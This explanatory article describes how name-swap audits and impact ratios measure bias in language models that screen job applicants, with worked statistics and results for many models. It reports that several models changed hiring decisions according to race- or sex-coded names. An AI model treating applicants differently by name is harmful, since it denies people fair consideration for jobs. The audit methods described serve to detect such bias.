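# Name-swap audits and impact ratios for language models that screen job applicants

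## How language models screen applicants and what an audit looks for

Employers often receive more job applications than their staff can read closely, and they have long used software to sort them. Since about 2023, more of that software has run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read a résumé and produce a summary, rating or recommendation. A screening agent is a language model that reads applications and scores, ranks, summarises, advances or rejects them, either alone or in a chain of steps.

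A screening agent can disadvantage one group of applicants without anyone intending it. It may respond to a name that suggests a person's race or sex, or reward details that are more common in one group's applications. Auditors test for these problems in two main ways. A name-swap audit gives the model the same application under names that signal different groups and compares the decisions. An impact ratio compares the rates at which real groups of applicants advance.

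### One application, from upload to decision

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a simple screening agent around 801 real applications from teachers seeking school district jobs in Texas. The models they used are now several generations old. For each applicant, they gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. The model first wrote a prose summary of the candidate's qualifications, a step meant to improve its ratings. It then rated the candidate's experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5 and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale, from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers set a cut-off at 3, 4 or 5 and advanced everyone whose recommendation was at or above it.

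Other designs ask for a decision instead of a number. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it a job posting and one candidate profile, and allowed it to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

What an employer learns about an applicant depends on the format of the model's output. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and compared six formats: a yes/no decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, from 72.0 to 59.5. Adding three preferred qualifications instead raised it to 81.2. The yes/no answer was "shortlist" every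 time. A score can therefore reflect a difference between résumés that doesn't change the yes/no decision. Whether that difference affects who is shortlisted depends on the cutoff score the employer sets.

Scores from different models also aren't directly comparable. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off on the 0–100 scale that best reproduced each model's own yes/no decisions. They got 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. With these cut-offs, an applicant who scores 65 would be shortlisted with either of the first two models and rejected with either of the others. An employer that changes models but keeps its old cut-off therefore changes its hiring rule, perhaps without noticing.

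Many systems have more steps than this. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, describe a chain that turns a hiring request into a list of requirements, retrieves a pool of candidates, filters the pool by fixed rules, ranks whoever remains, weighs the evidence on each criterion and then hands over to a person or takes an action. Mistakes early in the chain limit every later step. The ranking step cannot recover a qualified candidate whom the search step never retrieved, and a filter can harm candidates without anyone noticing if it treats a missing answer about work authorisation as a "no". An audit that tests only the scoring step can therefore miss the place where people drop out.

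*AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova and Zelenchuk, 2025) gives an example of the longer kind. The assistant it describes builds a profile from documents and video, checks it against public data, scores technical and cultural fit, deducts points for risk, and leaves the final decision to a person. On 64 real applicants for a Python programming job, it took 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 hours for an experienced recruiter.

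These savings depend on people reading less, so it matters what happens to applications below the cutoff. Commercial grading tools leave that to the recruiter, whether or not they use a language model. According to Workday's *Concept* (2023), a help page for its HiredScore product, candidates receive grades from A to D for how well their résumés match the job description, and recruiters can sort by grade or filter for the top ones. Workday adds that a candidate with a C or D may still suit the job very well. A recruiter who filters several hundred applications by grade may never see that candidate. Dayforce, another vendor, suggests in *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* that managers might spend less time screening by hand. It hides its grades for applicants who live in New York City, citing the city's legal requirements.

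### Score, threshold and selection rate

A screening agent gives each application a numerical score. The threshold is the lowest score at which an application advances, and a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who meet the threshold.

Suppose ten people apply for a job, five from group A and five from group B. The screening agent gives the applicants in group A scores of 88, 81, 76, 71 and 58. The applicants in group B get 84, 74, 69, 62 and 55. The selection rates then depend on the threshold:

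| Threshold | Group A advances | Group B advances |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 70 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 80 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Each applicant's score is the same in every row. An employer that sets the cut-off at 60 sees no gap, and one that sets it at 70 sees group A advance twice as often. Gaebler and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Texas teachers. Black and Hispanic applicants advanced more often than white applicants with a cut-off of 5, less often with a cut-off of 4, and at nearly the same rate with a cut-off of 3. The sample of 801 applicants was too small to estimate these differences precisely, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

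### Two questions about the same system

A name-swap audit tests whether applicants would have fared differently under another name. An auditor could take the application from group B that scored 69, change only the name to one typical of group A, and have the model score it again. If the new score is 72, the applicant now clears a threshold of 70. The name made the difference, provided the model scores identical input consistently, which the auditor has to check. The audit repeats this test over many applications. It requires no real applicants and no record of anyone's race or sex.

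To check whether groups advance at different rates, the auditor leaves the applications unchanged and counts how many applicants from each group got through. At a threshold of 70, the rates are 80% for group A and 40% for group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.5. The count requires real applicants and some knowledge of which group each belongs to, and it doesn't show why the rates differ. The applicants in group B may have had less relevant experience, or the screening agent may have given them lower scores because of their names or something else in the text.

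Each question roughly corresponds to a wrong under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the US federal ban on job discrimination (*§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code). Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, such as by rejecting an applicant whom the employer would have advanced had the person seemed to be of another race. Disparate impact means using a neutral procedure that disadvantages a protected group, unless the employer shows that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

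### Where the name swap came from

Researchers were testing human recruiters this way long before language models. By 1970, British social scientists were sending matched fictitious applications to real employers, a method called the correspondence study. American researchers also sent pairs of trained testers, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for jobs in person. Critics objected that even well-coached testers differ in ways an employer might notice. The testers also knew the purpose of the study, which could affect their behaviour. Paper applications avoid both problems.

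Much later work takes its design from *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by Bertrand and Mullainathan. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés, adapted from real ones posted online. For most ads they chose four suitable résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair an African-American-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records, because many of the people asked did not hear them that way.

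Résumés with white names received callbacks for interviews 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with African-American names. This gap of 3.20 percentage points means that white names received about 50% more callbacks, roughly the increase expected from eight additional years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap, since a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names. For 83% of the ads, none of the invented applicants received a callback. Employers favoured the white names for about 8.4% of the ads and the African-American names for about 3.5%.

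Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged weaknesses in their method, several of which also apply to tests of language models. They measured callbacks but could not translate these into job offers or wages. A name only suggests a race, so some employers may have missed the signal. People with racially distinctive names may also differ from other members of their racial group.

Nearly two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters used the method in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms, aiming for 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. They also randomly varied sex, age and other details. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with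 white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for the other details, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

These figures are the usual human baseline for a screening agent. The two gaps look similar in percentage points, at 3.2 and 2.1, but as a proportion of the contact rate for Black applicants they are about 50% and 9%. This is mainly because the large firms contacted a much larger share of applicants of both races. A comparison between a model and human recruiters therefore has to include the overall selection rate as well as the gap.

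Employers also vary considerably around the average. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. A single employer's recruiters may therefore discriminate much more or much less than average, and a model that discriminates less than the average recruiter could still make hiring less fair at a firm that had hardly any gap.

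An audit of a language model can improve on these experiments by keeping the résumé the same and changing only the name. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so the researchers sent different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. Gao and colleagues could give a model two profiles that differed only in the name, each in a separate request.

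A name-swap audit is precise only about the effect of names, so a system can pass it and still fail an impact-ratio audit. Gaebler and colleagues describe a screening agent that deletes names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex before the model rates the application. A name swap would correctly find no effect. Group B might still advance half as often as group A, because the groups differ in their qualifications or because the remaining text contains proxies, such as a club or a turn of phrase that correlates with group membership. A system can also fail the name-swap audit and pass the other. If a model takes three points off every application with a Black-sounding name, but the Black applicants in a pool are three points stronger on average, the selection rates may come out equal, for an impact ratio of 1. An employer that commissions only one of the audits, or a city that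 requires only one, can therefore miss the problem that the other is designed to find.

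## What a name-swap audit measures

A name-swap audit measures the name effect, which is the average change in score or selection rate when only the name on an application changes. Because the auditor changes nothing else, they can attribute this effect to the name.

### The procedure

The auditor starts with job postings and base applications that have no names yet. Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 entry-level US postings from Revelio Labs, a labour-market data company, and chose them to match the large firms in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. For each posting, they created four candidates with schools, grades, past employers and job titles suited to the area and industry.

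The base applications should vary in quality. If a model would advance a candidate under any name, or reject the candidate under any name, an auditor who records only yes/no decisions learns nothing from that application. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff of the recruitment firm ManpowerGroup, includes candidates who clearly don't match the job alongside candidates who do, for another reason. With only qualified candidates, an auditor could catch a system that demotes good applicants because of their identity, but would miss one that promotes unqualified applicants because of theirs.

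Gao's team then drew names at random from the lists of distinctively Black and distinctively white names that Bertrand and Mullainathan, and Kline and colleagues, had used. An audit needs many names per group because each name has its own associations, such as with social class. With only one name per group, an auditor couldn't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name.

The auditor then pairs names with applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, put each of 40 names on each of 12 résumés to make 480 applications. Using every name on every résumé lets an auditor check whether one unusual name drives the result. Gao's team instead gave each candidate only two names, one from each list, and used its requests to cover more jobs and candidates.

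The safest way to make the variants is to use a program that replaces only the name. Yashwant and colleagues had a language model write them, because they also wanted to vary age, disability and place of residence. A model that rewrites a résumé may accidentally change the apparent qualifications, so they suggest comparing each variant's match score with that of its base version. But the audit is testing that same score, so a drop could mean either that the rewrite weakened the résumé or that the system penalises the group.

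The auditor then sends each version to the model in a separate request, with the same prompt and settings. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero. They recorded the first "yes" or "no" in each answer and dropped answers that contained neither. Finally, the auditor compares the two decisions within each pair.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

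Suppose a model scores three applications 72, 80 and 61 under a name from group A, and 69, 80 and 58 under a name from group B. The differences are 3, 0 and 3, so the name effect is their average, 2 points in favour of group A.

With yes/no decisions, each pair can come out in four ways. Both versions may advance, or neither may, and in both cases the difference is zero. The other two outcomes are discordant pairs, in which only one version advances. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the group A version advances, *c* the number in which only the group B version does, and *n* the number of all pairs. The name effect on the selection rate is then

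(*b* − *c*) / *n*

The pairs that agree appear only in *n*. They affect the size of the gap as a share of all applications, but they don't show which group the model favours.

One example is OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, the oldest of the 14 models that Gao's team tested. It judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, each with one name from the list of Black-coded names and one from the list of white-coded names. The two rounded counts below are calculated from its overall selection rate of 91%.

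| | Black-coded version advances | Black-coded version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **White-coded version advances** | about 21,200 | 953 |
| **White-coded version rejected** | 443 | about 1,500 |

The model favoured the white-coded name in 953 pairs and the Black-coded name in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 pairs by 24,024 gives a name effect of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-coded names.

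Could chance have produced a split that uneven? McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no data, starts from the assumption that the name has no effect. Each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would then be as likely to fall one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. That would give about 698 on each side, with a typical deviation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is 255 above that. The test condenses the comparison into one number:

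χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If the name had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value as high as 186 would almost never occur.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't quite, because each posting supplied four of them. Gao's team therefore repeated the calculation on thousands of random samples of whole postings. The resulting 95% confidence interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the conclusion held.

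χ² measures how strong the evidence of a gap is, and it grows with the number of pairs, so even a small gap can produce a large value. A small value does not prove that a model is fair. How large the gap looks also depends on how it is expressed. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is very close to the 2.1 percentage points found among employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. But the model advanced nine in ten candidates, while those employers contacted only about a quarter, so the model's gap is about 2.4% of the selection rate for Black-coded names, compared with 9% for the employers. The model's gap looks larger when measured by rejections, because it rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often than white-coded ones.

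### Results for fourteen models

None of the 13 later models that Gao's team tested significantly favoured white-coded names. Seven of the 14 models appear below. A positive gap means the model favoured white-coded names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black-coded names.

| Model | Release | Selection rate | Gap (points) | Only white-coded version advances | Only Black-coded version advances | Discordant share of pairs |
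|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
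| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

Seven of the later models favoured Black-coded names by margins that are unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gap was 3.01 points, from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast also favoured Black-coded names, by about 0.4 points, but these gaps were not statistically significant after correcting for the 14 models tested. An audit needs this correction because, with many tests, some gaps will look significant by chance. The remaining four models showed no clear gap.

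The results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with results, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, although the smallest of these gaps was also not significant after the correction. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no difference. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, advancing only the woman in 3,926 pairs and only the man in 1,137. Models that leaned towards white-coded names also tended to lean towards men.

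Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. This fits the four OpenAI models in the table. The gap goes from 2.12 points in favour of white-coded names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 in favour of Black-coded names in GPT-4o-mini, and then to almost nothing in GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini. But the researchers could not test this explanation because they had no versions of the same model with and without that training. The claim about older models also rests on GPT-3.5-turbo alone, the panel's only model from 2023. The most recent model in the panel, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, which does not look like a steady return to neutrality.

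The design has other limits. Every model received the same short prompt, which asked for a one-word answer. For the GPT-5 models, the researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that such models can do before they answer, which an employer might well leave on. The candidates were presented as structured data fields, without the free text in which real applicants describe themselves. The job posting included only the firm, job title, location and date, with no description of the duties or requirements. The models therefore had little basis for judging whether a candidate suited the job, which may have increased the name's influence or made the answers more arbitrary.

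GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the test for race and 45% in the test for sex, although the prompt and the source of the postings were the same. The paper does not explain this difference, but it suggests that the answers were somewhat arbitrary. The difference does not invalidate the comparison within pairs, but it makes this model's selection rate a poor guide to how it would behave in use.

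Newer models give similar or smaller gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the hiring decisions of five, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They too switched reasoning off where they could. The overall selection rate was 56%, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 résumés, far fewer than Gao, but in both studies any average effect of race-coded names on recent models' yes/no decisions is small.

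### A zero average can hide many changed decisions

GPT-oss-120b has almost no average name effect (0.16 points, with a χ² of about 0.5), but it gave the two versions of the same candidate different decisions in 2,803 of its 24,024 pairs, more than one in nine. These discordant pairs split almost evenly, 1,382 one way and 1,421 the other, so they nearly cancel in the average. Gemma-4-31B has a larger and highly significant gap but only 547 discordant pairs. An applicant worried that another name would change the decision has more reason to worry about GPT-oss-120b, even though it does better on the standard measure.

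Directional bias and symmetric instability are separate properties. A model has directional bias if changing the name helps one group more often than the other, which makes the name effect nonzero. It has symmetric instability if changing the name changes decisions about equally often in each direction. A model can have both. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in the panel and the most discordant pairs.

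In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for symmetric instability in an earlier step of screening, the written summary. They assembled 1,073 synthetic résumés for 232 job titles and matched the résumés with real postings. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each résumé carried eight names in turn, one for each combination of male or female with white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B) wrote a four-sentence summary of every version. The first three sentences had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the person's experience fitted the job. The researchers ran every request twice, producing 982,656 summaries.

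The factual sentences changed little with the name. Average summary length differed by less than one word between groups, and the summaries sounded almost equally positive. An automatic fact-checker rated most of the factual sentences as supported by the résumé, whatever the name. The third sentence from GPT-4o-mini was the exception. The checker's estimate of its support, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.30 on average between the best-supported and worst-supported of the eight versions, though most of these sentences still passed the check.

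The fourth sentence varied more, though only in a minority of cases. The team scored each one from 0 to 1 again, this time for agency, or how far the wording presents the person as someone who takes the initiative. Average scores were nearly identical across groups, but large differences between two versions of one application were more common than chance would produce. The researchers counted a difference as large if only 5% of reruns with the same name produced a bigger one. When the name changed between an Asian man's and a white woman's, 9.6% of the differences in Gemma's summaries were that large, with 4.6% favouring the man and 5.0% favouring the woman.

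In one pair of summaries for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that the applicant had "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name. The agency scores were 0.08 and 0.90, respectively. Many recruiters would probably see a smaller difference, and no hiring professionals took part in the study. The scores show that the wording changed, but only a further test could show whether such changes affect decisions.

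The researchers ran that test with models in place of recruiters. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rated applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10 on the basis of the original résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the whole summary. They did this for 5,000 applications, each in eight versions. Eight versions make 28 possible pairs, and the flip rate is the share of those pairs in which one version reaches a cut-off and the other falls short. If one of the eight versions reaches the cut-off, 7 pairs out of 28 disagree. If four do, 16 disagree. With a cut-off of 6 and summaries written by Gemma, the average flip rates were:

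| What the judging model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When GPT-4o-mini judged the original résumés, it gave Black and Hispanic women an average score of 5.66 and white men 5.50, a small directional bias. When it saw only the evaluative sentence, the averages for all eight groups were within 0.04 of each other. An audit that compared only averages would therefore have flagged the résumé scores but not the sentence scores, even though the sentences produced more flips. The averages were probably so close because the summaries almost never mentioned the applicant's name, so the judge could respond only to the first model's wording.

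An employer would more likely use the whole summary than one sentence from it, and the evidence on whole summaries is mixed. The whole summary led to fewer flips than the original résumé when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and more when Gemma was. The risk was greater for the tenth of applications whose evaluative wording varied most. For 15.2% of these, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed by two points or more across the eight names when it read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumé.

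### Some decisions change without a new name

A model may give different answers when run twice on the same application. Every flip rate includes some of this variation, so an auditor has to measure it before attributing flips to names.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove variation between runs. At that setting a model always picks the most probable next word, and Gao's team describes the resulting decisions as deterministic. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial model services can still return different answers to the same request. Much of this variation comes from rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced differences in output to the type and number of processors and to how many requests they handle at once. These conditions slightly change the order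 of the calculations and thus the rounding errors. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows then differs too.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change their medical decisions when given the same case again. The researchers ran six models repeatedly on the same cases at the default settings. Depending on the model, the decision differed in 2.5% to 23.7% of comparisons between two runs. At a temperature of zero, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer became perfectly consistent, but a model accessed through a commercial service still gave different decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons, or 2.3%. These percentages do not carry over directly to hiring, because the cases were medical and most of the models were small. They are about as large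 as the shares of discordant pairs in Gao's results, which ranged from 2.3% to 15.2%.

The same researchers show exactly how a name effect and ordinary variation combine. Suppose a model advances an applicant with probability *p* under one name and *q* under another. Two runs under the first name disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs under the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). For one run under each name, the chance of disagreement is

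*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = [average of the two rerun rates] + (*p* − *q*)²

Suppose an applicant advances 50% of the time under one name and 60% under another. The flip rate, which is how often two runs disagree, is 50% for reruns with the first name and 48% for reruns with the second, an average of 49%. When the name is swapped between runs, the flip rate is 50%. A 10-point name effect would be very large in real hiring, but here it raises the flip rate by only one point. An auditor who finds similar flip rates for name swaps and reruns therefore can't conclude that names don't matter.

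The direction of the flips is much more informative than their number. Ordinary variation flips decisions either way equally often, so it would almost never produce a split as lopsided as 953 to 443. McNemar's test is therefore valid even for an inconsistent model, so Gao's main finding about GPT-3.5-turbo doesn't depend on whether a temperature of zero made the model fully consistent.

GPT-oss-120b's even split is harder to interpret. The model may have been inconsistent, or it may have favoured the Black-coded name for some candidates or jobs and the white-coded name for others, with the two effects cancelling out. To tell which, an auditor would have to run each application several times under each name and check whether the same candidates consistently do better under the same name. Gao and colleagues report no such reruns.

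Nghiem and colleagues reran every summary under the same name. Between two such runs, the agency score of GPT-4o-mini's evaluative sentence moved by 0.079 on average. Changing the name moved it by only 0.081, even for the pairs of groups with the most frequent large shifts. For Gemma, the figures were 0.025 and up to 0.048. GPT-4o-mini's wording was less stable than Gemma's, but almost none of that instability came from the name, which had more effect on Gemma. An auditor who looked only at the differences between names would have wrongly concluded that the name affected GPT-4o-mini more.

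The team made no such correction to the flip rates in its simulated hiring decisions, so the 8.8% and 10.2% for the evaluative sentence include an unknown number of flips that would have happened anyway. Other results from the study suggest that the number is considerable. Of the applications whose wording changed sharply with the name, between 72% and 88% also changed sharply when the name stayed the same, compared with about 20% if the two were unrelated. Part of this overlap arises because one odd summary can produce a large difference in both comparisons. Still, names seem to change the result mostly in cases where the model's output was already unstable.

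Reruns are a minimum standard because models also react to small edits that have nothing to do with race or sex. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing one sentence altered 14.1%. In another experiment with two other models, 14 of 24 tests found a change larger than reruns could explain, but 12 of those 14 changes were no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For résumé screening, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that even the most accurate language models it tested reversed many decisions after a rewrite that left the candidate's competence unchanged.

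In a name-swap audit, the natural harmless edit is to replace a name with another from the same group. *Bias in the Tails* found that large shifts in wording were usually less common between a man's and a woman's name of the same race than between names of different races. But the study used one surname for each racial group, such as Washington for all the Black applicants, so only swaps across races changed the surname as well as the first name. Yang's team found that models react more strongly when more of the text changes, so the bigger edit may explain part of the difference.

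Unstable decisions are a problem for applicants, whatever the cause. Nghiem and colleagues propose that employers run each application twice under the applicant's own name and have a person review those with very different results. This would require no information about race or sex, and they estimate that it would catch about three-quarters of the applications most sensitive to a name change. That estimate is probably too high for practical use because it draws on reruns under all eight names, and a single rerun under the applicant's one name would miss more of the unstable cases.

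## What an impact ratio measures

An impact ratio compares each group of real applicants with the group that advanced most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The most selected group always has a ratio of 1.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation for employers in New York City and includes an invented example of a tool that screens résumés for interviews. Four of the example's seven race and ethnicity groups appear below.

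| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

Of the 390 Black applicants, 170 advanced, or 43.6%. Dividing that by the 51.7% for white applicants gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculation doesn't include applicants' qualifications, and the comparison group is whichever group has the highest rate. In a second example from the same document, Hispanic applicants have the highest rate and white applicants have a ratio of 0.58.

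### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which they would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is not the legal test for discrimination. An employer with an impact ratio below 80% can still defend its procedure as related to the job, and one with a higher ratio can still face a claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). Critics cited in *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) call the 80% line an arbitrary compromise with no empirical basis.

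The ratio also gives no indication of how many people it rests on. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is exactly 0.8, and one fewer woman would bring it down to 0.6. Auditors therefore usually add a significance test. The standard choice is the pooled two-proportion z-test. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ their numbers of applicants. The pooled rate *p̂* is the share of all applicants in the two groups who advanced. Then

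*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The numerator is the gap between the two rates, and the denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. In that case, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. McNemar's test, which suits name-swap audits, would not work here because it needs paired results and the two groups consist of different people.

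For the white and Black applicants in the table, *p̂* is 582/1,187, or 0.490. The gap is 0.081 and the denominator is 0.031, so *z* is 2.62. The ratio of 0.84 is above the four-fifths line, but chance would not easily explain the gap. In the city's second example, 18 of 28 Hispanic applicants and 16 of 32 Black applicants score above the median. The ratio of 0.78 is below the line, but *z* is 1.11, so chance could easily have produced the gap.

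Many analysts require both conditions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 4 million applications screened with software from the vendor pymetrics, counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96. Neither of the two comparisons above would qualify, but the gap between white and Hispanic applicants in the city's second example would, because its ratio is 0.58 and its *z* is about 2.2. This test is stricter than the 1978 guidelines. Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than one-fifth can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

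### The same scores can give very different ratios

In the earlier example with ten applicants, group B had an impact ratio of 1 with a cut-off of 60 and 0.5 with a cut-off of 70. This isn't a quirk of small numbers. Suppose two large groups of equal size have scores that follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is about 0.77 standard deviations lower. The employer can set the cut-off anywhere:

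| Cut-off | Group A advances | Group B advances | Impact ratio | B's rejection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 90% | 0.92 | 5.0 |
| Median of all applicants | 65% | 35% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| High | 10% | 2% | 0.20 | 1.1 |

With the low cut-off, an applicant from group B is five times as likely to be rejected as one from group A (10% against 2%), even though the impact ratio of 0.92 is close to 1. With the high cut-off, the impact ratio is very low, although the rejection rates, 98% and 90%, are close. The ratio of rejection rates is more informative for a filter meant to remove a few unsuitable applicants, because rejecting people is all that such a filter does. For a tool that picks a short list from a large pool, the ratio of selection rates is a more natural measure.

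The z-test gives the same result whether the auditor counts applicants advanced or applicants rejected. With 100 applicants in each group, *z* is 2.38 for both the low and the high cut-off, because the gap is eight percentage points each time and *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is the same. But the four-fifths rule is easier to pass for tools that advance most applicants. If a tool advances at least 80% of every group, its impact ratio cannot be below 0.8.

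A hiring process with several steps can fall below the four-fifths line even if each step clears it. If group B advances at 0.85 times group A's rate in each of two steps, its ratio over both steps is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which an audit of either step alone would miss.

### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to make employers publish impact ratios for hiring software. Under its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, a company that hires or recruits in the city may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers and agencies must also post a summary of the results on their website and notify applicants who live in the city. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. It applies to jobs based at least partly in a New York City office, to fully remote jobs associated with one,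 and to employment agencies located in the city. The law does not require the vendor that built the tool to audit it.

The law covers a screening tool only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simplified output, such as a score, recommendation or ranking, and only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same model and only one may need an audit. For example, the law does not cover a recruiter's use of a language model's score as one of several equally important factors. It may not cover a model that only summarizes résumés either, since a summary is not clearly a score, recommendation or ranking. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of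 answers to common questions, the law also does not cover searches of résumé databases for people who have not applied.

For a tool that advances or classifies applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the first table. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor does the same with scoring rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, and may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data.

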